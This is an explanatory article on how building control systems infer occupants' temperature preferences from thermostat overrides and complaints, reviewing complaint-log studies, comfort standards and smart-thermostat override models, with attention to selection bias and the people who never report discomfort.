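# Learning what building occupants want from thermostat overrides and complaints

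## How an override or a complaint becomes evidence of preference

Building occupants sometimes turn a thermostat up or down, or tell building staff that a room is too cold, without being asked. Since the early 2000s, engineers have been developing control systems that treat these actions as data on the temperature people want and adjust the heating and cooling to match. Most occupants do neither on most days, so every such system also needs a rule, stated or not, for interpreting inaction. Researchers have studied the problem in offices, homes and a student dormitory, and a similar problem arises when robots and chatbots learn from human corrections and ratings.

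### Setpoints, zones and overrides

A thermostat compares the temperature of the surrounding air with a setpoint, the temperature someone has set the heating or cooling system to hold. Many buildings have two setpoints, for example 21.5°C for heating and 23.5°C for cooling. Engineers call the gap between them the deadband. While the room temperature is within the deadband, neither heating nor cooling runs, which saves energy and keeps the equipment from alternately heating and cooling the same air.

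*Improving energy efficiency in office buildings through adaptive control* (Gunay, 2016) describes a common arrangement in North American offices. A central unit filters the air, heats or cools it, and blows it through ducts to terminal boxes. Each box has a damper that controls how much of that air enters its zone, the part of the building that one thermostat governs. A zone often covers several rooms or desks, but its temperature is usually measured by a single sensor inside the wall thermostat. The building management system, the central computer network that runs this equipment, stores the setpoints and the daily schedule. An operator or technician chooses these defaults, which stay in force unless someone acts.

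An override is a person's manual change to a setpoint that an automatic system or an operator had chosen. Some buildings allow overrides, some do not, and others allow them within limits. BREEAM's *Occupant control*, guidance from a British scheme for certifying sustainable buildings, accepts limits so long as the range suits the building and its users. With such limits, someone who wants 26°C from a thermostat that stops at 24°C is recorded as requesting 24°C. Many thermostats also treat an override as a temporary hold and return to the default after a few hours or at the next scheduled change, so a person who always wants a warmer room has to repeat the override every day.

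Buildings respond slowly, too. Gunay ran a radiant heater for 20 hours in an empty office with the ventilation damper closed, and the room warmed from 16.5°C to barely 19.0°C. According to two surveys that Gunay cites, occupants who expect a quicker result tend to push the setpoint further than they want, hoping to speed up the change. The setpoint they leave then overstates the change they wanted.

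A complaint is an unsolicited report to building staff that a space is too hot or too cold. It affects the setpoint only if a staff member reads it, decides to act and picks a new value. Gunay, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling and analysis of unsolicited temperature setpoint change requests in office buildings*, analysed records from four large buildings. In three of them, staff changed setpoints after hot and cold complaints, and in the fourth, occupants changed setpoints themselves at their thermostats. Operators tended to make larger changes than occupants did, according to the summary of the study in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*. A log of complaint-driven changes therefore partly reflects the operator's judgement, or perhaps the operator's wish to avoid another complaint.

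### Where the default comes from

Operators seldom ask occupants what they want when choosing default settings. *Human-in-the-loop methods for occupant-centric building design and operation* (Favero, Møller and colleagues, 2022) traces the main comfort standards to the predicted mean vote, a model by the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger. The model uses air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity to predict the average rating a large group would give on a scale from cold to hot, with zero as neutral. A companion index converts that average into the percentage of people expected to be dissatisfied.

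The industry usually aims to satisfy 80 percent of occupants, so a building can meet the target with one in five dissatisfied. The target comes from Standard 55, published by the American engineering society ASHRAE (2009). It allows for 10 percent of people being dissatisfied with the temperature of their body as a whole, which corresponds to a predicted vote half a point above or below neutral, and for another 10 percent being uncomfortable in one part of the body, for example because of a draught.

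The model predicts the average response of a large group in steady conditions, so it is less reliable for particular people. A zone may hold six people, two of them next to a sunny window. Favero and colleagues cite an analysis of three databases of occupant surveys, which found that people in the most tightly controlled buildings were no more satisfied than others. A related standard model, which ties acceptable indoor temperatures to the weather outside, does poorly in homes. Nagy, Gunay and colleagues (2023) report in *Ten questions concerning occupant-centric control and operations* that 84.8 percent of the dissatisfied votes in one dataset came from conditions inside the range that 80 percent of people should accept.

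Well before anyone wrote an algorithm to learn from complaints, operators used phone complaints as a second, informal source of information. Gunay observes that operators tend to choose cautious setpoints that keep complaints few, with little thought for energy.

### Control that learns from occupants

Occupant-centric control runs heating, cooling or lighting using data on whether people are present and what they prefer. Nagy and colleagues distinguish systems that respond to presence, for example by letting an empty floor cool down, from systems that learn preferences. The MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *A Simpler Path to Occupant-Centric Control in Existing Buildings* (2026) describes a ten-month trial in two university buildings, in which occupant-centric control used over 40 percent less energy than a fixed night-time schedule. It also reports that such control remains uncommon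 because it often needs sensors and computing that older buildings lack.

A system can learn occupants' preferences by asking them or by watching what they do. Asking gives clearer answers but wears people out. *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (Tekler, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to reduce this burden by questioning occupants only in the conditions where an answer would be most informative. In a simulation built on the recorded preferences of 58 people, the method cut the answering effort by 31 percent and kept predicted satisfaction above 98 percent.

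Learning from thermostat changes and complaints takes no extra effort from occupants, and building systems often store both already. In a private office, the log reflects one person's taste even if that person isn't identified. Someone who crosses the room to change the thermostat probably cares about the result, whereas answering a survey takes little effort. But the change doesn't show why the person made it, so *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings* (2020) recommends also asking occupants frequent questions about their reasons.

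Here, a signal is any recorded act that someone takes as evidence of preference, such as an override, complaint, vote, correction or rating. Silence is a period with no signal, whatever the reason. *From occupants to occupants*, a 2021 review by Yang, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, describes two ways of interpreting thermostat data. Some researchers assume that people are comfortable as long as the room holds its setpoint. Others treat each adjustment as a mark of discomfort and build a comfort model from the adjustments. Both approaches require an assumption about silence, usually that people are comfortable.

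A 2021 ASHRAE Journal article uses thermostat override logs to choose setpoints, treating the temperature at which overrides are least frequent as the best one. Its statistical model estimates the probability that someone will override a thermostat in the next 15 minutes at each indoor temperature. As a room warms, requests for more heat become rarer and requests for less heat become more common. In the building studied, the combined frequency was lowest between 21.5°C and 23.5°C, so the article recommends 21.5°C as the default for the heating season and 23.5°C for the cooling season.

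Some newer systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, measures the results and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward, a number it is designed to maximize. In a building, reward might go down with every unit of energy used and every override. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) treats infrequent overrides as a sign that its controller has adapted to what occupants need. That is a fair inference if unhappy occupants override. If they don't, a program that loses reward only when someone acts will get the same score whether occupants are comfortable or have resigned themselves to discomfort.

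### From discomfort to a record

A person's dissatisfaction appears in a log only if they are in the building, know that a control or a complaint line exists, believe that it works, think the change is worth the trouble, and feel free to make it in front of colleagues who may want the opposite.

The reporting probability is the chance that a dissatisfied person produces a signal in a given period, here one working day. For dissatisfied people it breaks down as

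P(signal) = P(present) × P(aware | present) × P(willing | present, aware) × P(free | present, aware, willing)

where the bar means "among those who are". Since each factor counts only the people who cleared the earlier hurdles, the product holds even when the hurdles are related, as they surely are. The following values are invented, purely to show the size of the effect:

0.6 × 0.76 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18

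In an example with 100 dissatisfied occupants, 60 are in the building that day, about 46 of those know of a control that works, 23 of those think it worth using, and 18 of those feel free to use it. About four in five therefore leave no trace. No single step excludes more than about half of the people who reach it, and removing any one step would still leave most of the 100 unrecorded. If everyone who knew of a working control thought it worth using, the share leaving a trace would rise only from 18 to 36 percent.

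With the same numbers, a floor can appear to meet the 80 percent target even if every occupant is dissatisfied. If 18 percent send a signal on a given day, an operator who counts everyone else as satisfied will conclude that 82 percent are satisfied.

Collecting data for longer helps only up to a point. If a person's chance of clearing all four hurdles were independent from day to day, nearly nine in ten persistently dissatisfied people would send at least one signal within ten working days. But someone who doesn't know about the thermostat on Monday probably doesn't know on Friday either, and a shy person stays shy. If awareness and social freedom are fixed traits, a log can capture at most about 61 percent of dissatisfied people (0.76 × 0.8), however long it runs.

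Evidence from real offices is patchy but gives reason to take each hurdle seriously. On presence, Nagy and colleagues note that by 2017, before the pandemic, the share of Canadian office workers who spent fewer than three days a week at their workplace had reached 47 percent. On awareness, *Genie* (2016), a long-running comparison of physical and software thermostats in offices, found that occupants misunderstood how their thermostats worked and improvised when they were uncomfortable. A dormitory experiment, described later, tests knowledge and effort directly. On willingness, Gunay cites a survey in which more than 60 percent of office workers said they touched the thermostat less than once a month, perhaps because they were content or because they had given up. Complaining may be harder still, since the person has to wait and rely on somebody else, and Nagy and colleagues suggest that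 it can be more stressful than turning a dial. They also cite research in which people felt less control over a room the more others shared it.

The log can also include changes that aren't responses to the temperature. Some people change the thermostat at the same hour every day, whatever the temperature. In *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, Sharma (2025) attributes overrides partly to such routine and partly to discomfort that builds up over time. *Genie* also recorded thermostats that changed their own settings because of errors.

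### Who and what the record favours

If everyone had the same reporting probability, a low one would be only a minor problem. An operator who knew it was 0.18 could divide nine complaints by 0.18 to estimate that about 50 people were dissatisfied, and the balance between hot and cold complaints would be correct on average. Selection bias, which arises when the people or moments recorded differ systematically from those left out, is more serious. It takes three forms in overrides and complaints.

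The record overrepresents vocal occupants, meaning people with a high reporting probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 people on a floor feel too warm and each has a reporting probability of 0.1, while 10 feel too cold and each has a probability of 0.6. The log will show about three complaints of heat and six of cold. An operator who follows it will turn up the heating on a floor where three-quarters of the dissatisfied people are already too warm. The people affected by a setting who send no signal are called the silent majority, though they are not necessarily content and may disagree with each other.

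The data also overrepresents people who stay in a space for a long time. If discomfort has to build up before people act, as Sharma argues, a visitor who spends 20 minutes in a cold meeting room will usually leave before adjusting the thermostat or complaining. Someone who works from home because the office is cold drops out of the data altogether, though they may have the strongest preference in the building. Schedules are skewed in a related way. The ASHRAE Journal points out that the occupants with the most extreme hours determine when a shared zone operates, so one person who arrives at six in the morning and another who leaves at nine in the evening can keep the whole zone heated for fifteen hours.

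Last, the record is biased towards the default setpoint. The bias is crudest when a system counts every hour without an override as evidence for the current setpoint, because nearly all the evidence from a building that has always run at 22°C will then favour 22°C. The ASHRAE Journal's method avoids this by estimating how likely an override is at each temperature, but it can't correct for adaptation. Gunay notes that a thin cardigan shifts the most comfortable temperature by about 1.5°C, so people who have spent years in a cool office and keep a cardigan there will seldom override the setpoint, and their lack of overrides will look like a preference for cool rooms. The default isn't always close to what people want, either. In the four buildings that Gunay and colleagues studied, most requests were to raise the 22°C default in the cooling season or to lower it in the heating season. The direct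 check is to change the default and see whether the temperature at which overrides are least likely changes with it.

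## Complaint logs from commercial buildings

The first published analysis of unsolicited complaints in buildings appears to be Federspiel's *Statistical Analysis of Unsolicited Thermal Sensation Complaints in Commercial Buildings* (1998). Federspiel, an engineer at Johnson Controls, which makes building control systems, had looked for an earlier one and found none. Many questionnaires had asked office workers how comfortable they were, but the share who tick "too cold" on a form may differ from the share who phone to complain. He instead analysed two computerised complaint logs, which together covered 690 buildings and about 23,500 people.

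### The two logs

In both sets of buildings, an occupant with a problem called a dispatcher, who entered the call in a database and sent a technician. Log A covers the year starting in September 1995 at a site near the Gulf coast of Texas, where about 7,500 people worked in 115 structures ranging from trailers to large office buildings. Log B covers January to late April 1997 in 575 buildings across the American Midwest with about 16,000 workers.

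Dispatchers for Log B took complaints of every kind. Of the 11,521 entries, 1,622 were about heat or cold, more than were about any single kind of breakdown, such as burnt-out bulbs or clogged toilets. Log A's 2,405 entries were all about temperature, humidity or air movement, with 1,373 "too hot" and 950 "too cold".

Log A also included temperatures. Most callers read the thermometer on their thermostat to the dispatcher, and technicians took a second reading after dealing with the problem. Hot callers reported 79.9°F (26.6°C) on average and cold callers 65.7°F (18.7°C), and the hot and cold callers' readings barely overlapped. Federspiel calculated that about 96.5 percent of the complaints would not have occurred if the buildings had stayed between 70°F and 75°F (about 21°C to 24°C). He concluded that differences in taste explained very few of the complaints and that most came from faults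 and poor temperature control.

The technicians' second readings fit that conclusion. Excluding serious breakdowns, rooms that had been too hot averaged 74.5°F after the visit, and rooms that had been too cold averaged 73.4°F. If the people who complained of heat had simply preferred cooler rooms, their rooms should have ended up cooler than those of the people who complained of cold. They ended up warmer, though some rooms may still have been cooling down or warming up. Of the actions technicians and operators took, 71 percent involved adjusting a control setting.

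The temperatures that callers report may be somewhat unreliable. About 36 percent of the hot complaints came at 79°F or below and 52 percent at 80°F or below, so roughly one in six came at exactly 80°F. Federspiel suggests that people may round to familiar numbers when they read a dial. He also considers the possibility that seeing "80" itself prompts some people to call, in which case some of the logged complaints are reactions to the thermometer reading.

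### The neutral temperature

Federspiel also used the two sets of readings to infer the temperature at which the callers would have felt neither hot nor cold, because people don't call to report feeling that way.

He discarded outliers, because staff had mistyped some figures, then calculated the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the remaining temperatures, separately for hot and cold complaints. He assumed that each set followed a bell-shaped normal curve and drew both curves on the same temperature scale. The cold curve peaks in the mid-60s Fahrenheit and falls as the temperature rises, while the hot curve climbs towards a peak near 80°F. He defined the neutral temperature as the point where the curves cross. It was 75.8°F in summer and 75.1°F in winter for women, and 75.6°F in summer and about 73.6°F in winter for men.

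An obvious worry is exposure, meaning how often each temperature occurred in the first place. Federspiel himself warns that a low number of complaints at an extreme temperature may only mean that the buildings seldom reached it. The crossing point turns out to be fairly well protected from this. Suppose the buildings spend a share g(T) of their time at temperature T, and that while they are there, hot complaints arrive at a rate h(T) and cold complaints at a rate c(T). Then

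hot complaints at T = g(T) × h(T) × total time

cold complaints at T = g(T) × c(T) × total time

Both lines contain g(T), so wherever the two counts are equal, h(T) and c(T) must be equal too, however rare that temperature was.

This is exactly true only for raw counts. Federspiel scaled both curves to the same total area, although hot complaints outnumbered cold ones. Restoring the actual counts, using the averages and standard deviations he gives for all callers, lowers the crossing by only about 0.3°F. If cold people were twice as likely to phone as equally uncomfortable hot people, the crossing would rise by only a little over 0.5°F.

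The choice of curve matters more, because very few people complained near the crossing point and its position therefore depends on the thin tails of two curves whose shape Federspiel assumed. With outliers included, the crossing point calculated from his figures for all callers is about 73.3°F, roughly 2°F below three of his four estimates. That difference is as large as any he found between summer and winter or between men and women.

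Even a precise crossing point would only give the temperature at which hot and cold complaints are equally common. Cold complaints are spread over a wider range of temperatures than hot ones, and Federspiel suggests this is partly because people can put on a jumper or move around when they are cold. If they do this instead of complaining, hot and cold complaints will be equally common at a lower temperature than hot and cold discomfort.

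### How much the 96.5 percent depends on exposure

A more serious problem with the 96.5 percent figure is that it doesn't account for how long rooms spent at each temperature. Few complaints came from rooms between 70°F and 75°F partly because rooms were not always in that range. If operators had kept them there all year, people would have spent more hours at those temperatures, and some would have complained.

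Federspiel had no record of the buildings' temperatures, so he used the readings that came with complaints about humidity and air movement, reasoning that those problems have little to do with how warm a room is. He estimated an average of 73.9°F. The standard deviation was 4.7°F at the time of the call and 1.3°F after the technician's visit, and he assumed the buildings' true standard deviation was between the two.

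These figures allow a rough correction. If temperatures followed a normal curve, the rooms were between 70°F and 75°F for 39 to 80 percent of the time. The remaining 3.5 percent of complaints amounts to about 81 calls. Scaling that to a full year in the range gives roughly 100 to 210 calls and lowers the share of complaints avoided to between 91 and 96 percent, so Federspiel's main finding still holds.

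His own estimate of what a better control system could achieve is lower. He assumed that automation would have prevented every complaint that staff resolved by changing a setting or switching equipment on or off, but none of those reported at temperatures between 71°F and 74°F. Thermal complaints would then have fallen by 71 percent, from 2,323 to 679. He valued this reduction at about a fifth of the site's labour costs for maintaining heating and cooling. His employer sold such systems, and his assumption that automation would prevent every complaint staff resolved in those ways is generous.

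### The people who did not call

Federspiel points out that dissatisfied people do not necessarily complain, though those who complain are presumably dissatisfied. In Log A, 2,323 thermal complaints from about 7,500 people come to 0.31 per person per year. Log B, which covers 113 days in a different region and includes no summer, scales up to about 0.33. On average, a person phoned about the temperature about once every three years.

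Surveys find far more dissatisfaction than that. *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied with their thermal comfort* (Karmann, Schiavon and Arens, 2018) covers questionnaires that the University of California, Berkeley, collected from 52,980 occupants of 351 office buildings, mainly in North America. On a seven-point scale, 43 percent were dissatisfied with the temperature, 19 percent neutral and 38 percent satisfied. Only 8 percent of the buildings met the industry's target of 80 percent satisfied occupants, even with neutral votes counted as satisfied.

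If 43 percent of the people at the Texas site had felt the same way, about 3,200 of them would have been dissatisfied. The dispatcher would have received about nine thermal complaints per working day, or one for every 350 dissatisfied people.

The comparison is loose because the buildings differ and the survey asked about the temperature in general, so a person who answered "dissatisfied" may have been uncomfortable on only some days. Many occupants also don't respond to surveys. Huizenga, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2006), in *Air Quality and Thermal Comfort in Office Buildings*, used an earlier, smaller version of the Berkeley data, in which 42 percent were dissatisfied, and reported an average response rate of 46 percent. If dissatisfied people are more likely to respond, the true share is lower. But even if nobody who ignored the survey was dissatisfied, about a fifth of all occupants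 would have been.

Federspiel may well be right that faults cause most complaints, but that doesn't mean they cause most dissatisfaction. In the survey Huizenga and colleagues analysed, the most common reasons for dissatisfaction were that a person's area was hotter or colder than other areas, that the thermostat was out of reach, and that other people kept adjusting it. Someone who is mildly uncomfortable at 72°F every day, next to a thermostat that a colleague controls, has little to report to a dispatcher.

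The number of complaints also doesn't show how many people complained. Log A listed callers' names, but Federspiel treated the entries as independent, arguing that one person's ratings of the same conditions vary about as much as different people's ratings do. This is reasonable for the temperatures at which people feel hot, but it doesn't account for how readily they call. Someone who called every week would make about 50 entries a year. From the names, he identified 963 callers as women and 938 as men, but he couldn't tell whether women called more often because he didn't know how many worked at the site.

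Complaints and satisfaction are nonetheless related. In *Correlation between temperature satisfaction and unsolicited complaint rates*, Wang, Federspiel and Arens (2005) compared survey ratings with complaint rates in a maintenance database and judged the relationship good enough to support a method of estimating the cost of thermal discomfort. A complaint rate can therefore help rank buildings, even though we can learn very little from it about any one person.

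### Predicting how often people will call

Federspiel (2000), in *Predicting the frequency and cost of hot and cold complaints in buildings*, went on to build a mathematical model of complaints. It starts from the idea that people complain once they are hot or cold enough and have run out of ways to cope. Each person then has something like a threshold, and a complaint occurs when the temperature crosses it. Counting such events is the subject of level-crossing theory, a branch of the mathematics of random fluctuations. For a temperature that wanders around its average in a normal pattern, the theory's standard result is

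upward crossings per hour = (s / 2πσ) × exp(−(L − m)² / 2σ²)

where m is the average temperature, σ its standard deviation, L the threshold, and s the standard deviation of the hourly rate of change.

In the formula, the number of calls depends strongly on how steadily a system holds its temperature. If the temperature averages 73.9°F and a person complains at 80°F, raising the standard deviation from 2°F to 3°F increases the number of crossings about thirteenfold, provided the rhythm of the fluctuations stays the same. This is consistent with Federspiel's earlier claim that poor control produces most complaints.

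However, it counts only the moment of crossing. A room that crosses someone's threshold on Monday morning and stays past it until Friday counts as one event, while a room that drifts back and forth across the threshold counts as many. Lasting discomfort can therefore look better than brief, repeated discomfort.

The model then multiplies the number of complaints by the time staff need to respond and by their hourly pay. An operator can compare this cost with the energy saved by letting a building run warmer in summer or cooler in winter. The calculation includes discomfort only when it leads to a service call, so it leaves out people who never complain.

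The model did poorly when researchers tried it on other buildings. *Recalibration of the complaint prediction model* (2004) used temperature and complaint records from six buildings in three regions. The model's predictions had a low correlation with observed complaints, and it predicted too few hot complaints. After the researchers adjusted the model to the new data, the correlation rose to 0.49, so the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

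In one test, the average temperature of a building rose by 3°F. The adjusted model predicted 5.3 times as many hot complaints, but the log had 2.4 times as many. The researchers attributed the gap to underreporting, which the building's chief engineer had noticed. They may be right, in which case more than half of the expected complaints never reached the log. But the occupants could also have dressed more lightly, or the model could have been wrong about how people respond to heat. Researchers can't tell which explanation is correct from a complaint log alone.

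### When operators make the change

As the previous section noted, Gunay and colleagues found that operators acting on complaints made larger setpoint changes than occupants did at their own thermostats. Bruce-Konuah, Jones and Fuertes report in *Physical environmental and contextual drivers of occupants' manual space heating override behaviour* that the same study found more frequent setpoint changes where occupants had control. In that study, indoor temperature alone helped predict occupants' changes, while both indoor and outdoor temperature helped predict those that followed complaints.

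One explanation is that turning a dial is easy, so people do it early and make small changes. Phoning takes more effort, so people wait until they are really uncomfortable, and the operator then makes a change large enough to resolve the complaint. Operators may also respond to the weather as well as to the caller. Only one of the four buildings gave occupants control, so some of the difference could be specific to that building. Whatever the cause, a system that treated both kinds of record as equivalent would infer that people in the complaint-driven buildings wanted changes less often but more strongly.

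Operators also have their own reasons to keep calls down. Goins and Moezzi (2012), in *Links between occupant complaint handling and building performance*, studied two American office buildings through surveys and interviews with staff. In the smaller one, which housed about 65 people, the owner had dismissed the previous maintenance contractor for failing to keep people comfortable, and the new contractor feared being dismissed too. Its staff adjusted the system for whoever complained. Because the system linked different parts of the building, each adjustment made somebody else too hot or too cold. One occupant wrote that "policy should be one temp for all areas: 72F".

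The larger building, with about 600 workers, had a formal complaints procedure and an anonymous suggestion box that the chief executive read. Some of its operations staff were executives and had less to fear from complaints. They dealt with foul smells near the lifts and worked on cold areas, but had done little in response to years of complaints about colleagues' perfume. Nearly nine in ten survey respondents in each building were satisfied with it overall, so both were good buildings by the usual measure.

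Goins and Moezzi add that fear of complaints can lead operators to run the heating or cooling from long before anyone arrives until long after everyone leaves. The log then contains few complaints, which looks like evidence that the schedule is right.

### Complaints as fault reports

If Federspiel is right about the cause of most complaints, a control system could learn the wrong preferences from them. Suppose a damper jams and an office reaches 80°F. The occupant who calls wants the damper repaired. A system that treated the call as a preference for a cooler room would lower the setpoint, which would do nothing while the damper stayed jammed and would leave the room too cold after the repair.

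Later work on maintenance records supports this way of reading complaints. *Using Work-Order Data to Extract Building Performance Metrics* (ASHRAE, 2020), by Burak Gunay, Scott Bucking and Saptak Dutta, describes an analysis of four years of records from four large buildings in Ottawa. Complaints were concentrated on a few floors. Hot complaints had a secondary peak at 2 p.m., when indoor temperatures were highest, which the researchers linked to façades with too much glass. They also found an unexpectedly large number of cold complaints on summer days when it was below 10°C outside, probably because a fixed seasonal schedule kept the cooling on regardless of the weather. In each case, engineers could identify a fixable problem from the time and place of the complaints, without knowing what temperature any caller preferred.

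Operators often take the opposite view. *Communication Breakdown*, by Ruiz, Day and colleagues, reports on interviews with 72 building operators in seven countries. Many saw dissatisfaction as personal preference rather than a sign that the building was performing badly, and some had concluded that certain occupants would never be comfortable. The operators also said they tended to hear of a problem only once people were very uncomfortable. If Federspiel's findings apply to their buildings, operators who put complaints down to preference are dismissing the calls most likely to reveal a fault.

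Complaints also don't always indicate a fault. In *Comfort and occupancy data for FDD system*, a Dutch report on automatic fault detection, Guerra-Santin and Upasani (2023) warn that people sharing a room may want different conditions, and that occupants often misidentify what is bothering them. Some, for example, complain of stale air when the air is too dry. Guerra-Santin and Upasani therefore recommend checking complaints against sensor readings. One or two complaints are weak evidence of a fault, but frequent complaints about the same problem can be treated as symptoms of one, provided the operator has defined normal conditions.

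Guerra-Santin and Upasani also distinguish finding faults from choosing setpoints. Reports of discomfort are enough to find faults, but a system that learns to choose a setpoint also needs to know when occupants are comfortable, and a complaint line doesn't collect that information.

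## Overrides of smart thermostats in homes

Someone who feels cold at home can change the setpoint without going through a dispatcher or an operator. A smart (internet-connected) thermostat records the new setpoint, the room temperature and often whether anyone is moving about. ecobee, which makes these thermostats, invites customers to donate their anonymised records to researchers, and much of the research on overrides in homes relies on these donations. Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed 1,263 Californian homes in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), and warn that the donated records overrepresent newer and larger homes and people with higher incomes.

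### How long people wait

Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used records from 27,764 ecobee thermostats to model how soon people change a setpoint after the previous change. They concentrated on 1,410 homes whose owners said they lived alone, so that each log would reflect one person. They kept only changes made within two hours of the previous one, and only if the person seemed to be home the whole time. When someone is home, motion sensors of this kind detect them only about a third of the time, so Kane and Sharma counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections as time at home.

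Among changes of 2°F, half came within about 30 minutes. Among changes of 8°F, half came within about 15. For the cooling season, the fitted curve for this halfway point is

time in hours = 0.5368 × exp(−0.083 × size of the change in °F)

which gives 27 minutes for 2°F and 17 minutes for 8°F. The curve for the heating season is similar. Kane and Sharma conclude that people act faster the more uncomfortable they are, and suggest that electricity companies could use the curves to decide how far and for how long to shift customers' thermostats.

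The "size" in the formula is how far the person changed the setting. As in offices, this can overstate the discomfort of someone in a hurry. After a first change, about 20 percent of users made several more in a row, which Kane and Sharma link to the mistaken belief that a thermostat works like a valve.

The curve also describes only people who overrode the change within two hours. It can't give the chance that a 2°F shift will provoke an override, because that would require counting the 2°F shifts that people put up with. It doesn't predict the waiting time for individual changes well either. In a 2025 dissertation that extends this work, Sharma gives the curve's typical error as 55 to 58 minutes, compared with 62 to 64 minutes for a model that assumes the same waiting time for every change.

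More than half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the same person had chosen earlier, so they weren't overrides of the automatic schedule. Equipment faults, which Federspiel blamed for most office complaints, probably explain few of the manual changes, because the indoor temperature was within 1°F of the setpoint more than three-quarters of the time while people were at home.

Because about 60 percent of setpoint changes increased energy use, Kane and Sharma assumed that people made changes to become more comfortable. The other 40 percent are harder to explain this way. They include turning the heating down before bed, and some may have been made to save money. They also came sooner after the previous change than the changes that increased energy use.

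### Thermal frustration

Sharma explains the delay by the gradual build-up of discomfort mentioned earlier. Under this thermal frustration theory, a person changes the thermostat when the accumulated discomfort passes a threshold. The dissertation states it as

TF[k] = (α × TF[k − 1] + β × (T_in[k] − T_C)) × motion

with a manual change at step k if TF[k] > TF_λ

where TF[k] is the frustration at time step k, T_in the indoor temperature, T_C the person's comfort temperature and TF_λ the threshold. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier frustration that carries over, and β, also between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person feels the current discomfort. "Motion" is 1 if the sensors detect someone and 0 if they don't, so frustration drops to zero when the person leaves. As written, frustration builds up only in rooms that are too warm, and the sign has to be reversed for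 cold ones.

As an invented example, suppose α is 0.9, β is 1, the threshold is 15 and each step lasts five minutes. If the room is 8°F too warm, frustration is 8 after one step and 15.2 after two, so the person acts within ten minutes. The person takes 35 minutes to act if the room is 3°F too warm, and 70 minutes if it is 2°F too warm. At 1°F, frustration levels off at 10 and the person never acts, so the theory allows for lasting discomfort that the log doesn't record.

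Sharma compared it with two simpler theories. Under delayed response theory, people act once a fixed time τ has passed since the last setpoint change, whatever the temperature:

manual change at step k if t[k] − t_last > τ

Under comfort zone theory, they act as soon as the room leaves a range they find acceptable:

manual change at step k if T_in[k] < T_C,low or T_in[k] > T_C,up

Sharma tested the theories on 634 thermostats with at least 25 manual changes each. For each home, Sharma tried a range of values for each theory's parameters, fitted a statistical model that turned the result into a probability of a manual change, and checked the model's predictions for every five-minute interval in held-out data. A second round left out the roughly half of changes that looked routine, judging by the times of day when that household usually adjusted its thermostat.

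Sharma scored the theories with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and the area under the curve (AUC). The MCC runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is no better than guessing. The AUC, given here as a percentage, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random interval with a manual change than to a random interval without one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Theory | MCC, all changes | MCC, routine removed | AUC, all changes | AUC, routine removed |
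|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | 0.077 | 0.098 | 47.25 | 38.95 |
| Comfort zone | 0.090 | 0.11 | 44.35 | 47.09 |
| Thermal frustration | 0.064 | 0.096 | 45.85 | 49.40 |

Sharma prefers the AUC, because a utility loses more from an override it failed to foresee than from a false alarm, and on that measure thermal frustration does best once routine changes are gone. But its score of 49.40 is no better than a coin toss, and comfort zone theory has the higher MCC in both rounds. The dissertation's abstract presents thermal frustration as the better predictor, while its discussion concedes that the results can't establish this. (A later chapter gives an MCC of 49.40, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1 and is evidently the AUC.)

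The poor scores from real homes are partly due to the scoring method, which counts a change predicted six minutes too early as two errors, a false alarm in one interval and a miss in another. Routine changes are a bigger problem, as a simulation in the dissertation shows. Sharma simulated occupants who followed thermal frustration theory exactly, with α set to 0.9. Given only the changes caused by discomfort, the method recovered the 0.9 and predicted every change. With routine changes mixed in, it estimated α as 0.4. A filter for routine changes caught only 170 of 769, and after filtering the estimate was 0.75 or 0.85, with an MCC of 0.14. Because routine changes can produce poor scores even when the theory is true, the scores from real homes neither refute nor support it.

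The method also assumes that people who don't override the thermostat are comfortable. Sharma estimates a person's comfort temperature as the average indoor temperature while they are at home and no manual setting is in force. Someone who has put up with 66°F for years would get a comfort temperature of about 66°F, and the model would record no frustration.

The test also excluded people who seldom touch the thermostat, because it required at least 25 changes per home. Using one model for everybody doesn't solve this problem. The single pooled model in the dissertation had an MCC of 0.002, and *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data*, which covers more than 100,000 thermostats, reports that a single model predicted extremely poorly and that dividing users too finely left too little data per group. The best results came from a moderate number of groups. A grouped model therefore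 has to use other people's data to infer the preferences of the occupants who are least likely to report their own.

### Why people touch the thermostat

A thermostat log can't show whether someone changed the setting out of habit or discomfort, so Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024), a team that included Kane, asked people directly. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, they sent short questionnaires to the phones of adults in 20 households in Colorado and Massachusetts. Some questionnaires followed a change to the thermostat, some came at random moments while the person was at home, and people could also fill one in whenever they liked. Each took under ten seconds and asked whether the person wanted to be warmer or cooler, how strongly, and what they had done in the past hour that might affect their temperature, such as opening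 a window or changing clothes. The last question asked them to explain why in their own words.

Of 528 responses, 220 included a reason. Two researchers sorted the reasons into categories without seeing the other answers, and could put a reason in more than one. The most common category was reactions to discomfort, such as "Too cold", with 118 of the 220 reasons. Outdoor conditions came up 36 times, other people in the household 19 times, routine 18 times and money once. Pathak and colleagues classify 47 percent of the responses as at least partly non-thermal.

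The 220 reasons come from both kinds of prompt and cover everything people had done in the past hour, including closing blinds and turning on fans, so 118 of 220 isn't the share of thermostat changes caused by discomfort. The "non-thermal" group also appears to include people who closed the blinds to keep a room cool later, and they were thinking about temperature even if they weren't yet uncomfortable.

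The random prompts serve as a comparison group. If a third of the people who had just changed their thermostat also said they had changed clothes in the past hour, that would suggest a link only if the share were different in an ordinary hour. Pathak and colleagues found that people were more likely to have used a fan in the hour before a thermostat change than before a random prompt. The paper is inconsistent about clothing and physical activity. According to the abstract, changes in them were less common before thermostat changes, but according to one passage in the results, they were more common. People reported using portable heaters only in response to random prompts, although the abstract reports no significant difference. If the pattern is real, some people who are cold turn on a heater instead of changing the thermostat, so the thermostat log doesn't show their discomfort.

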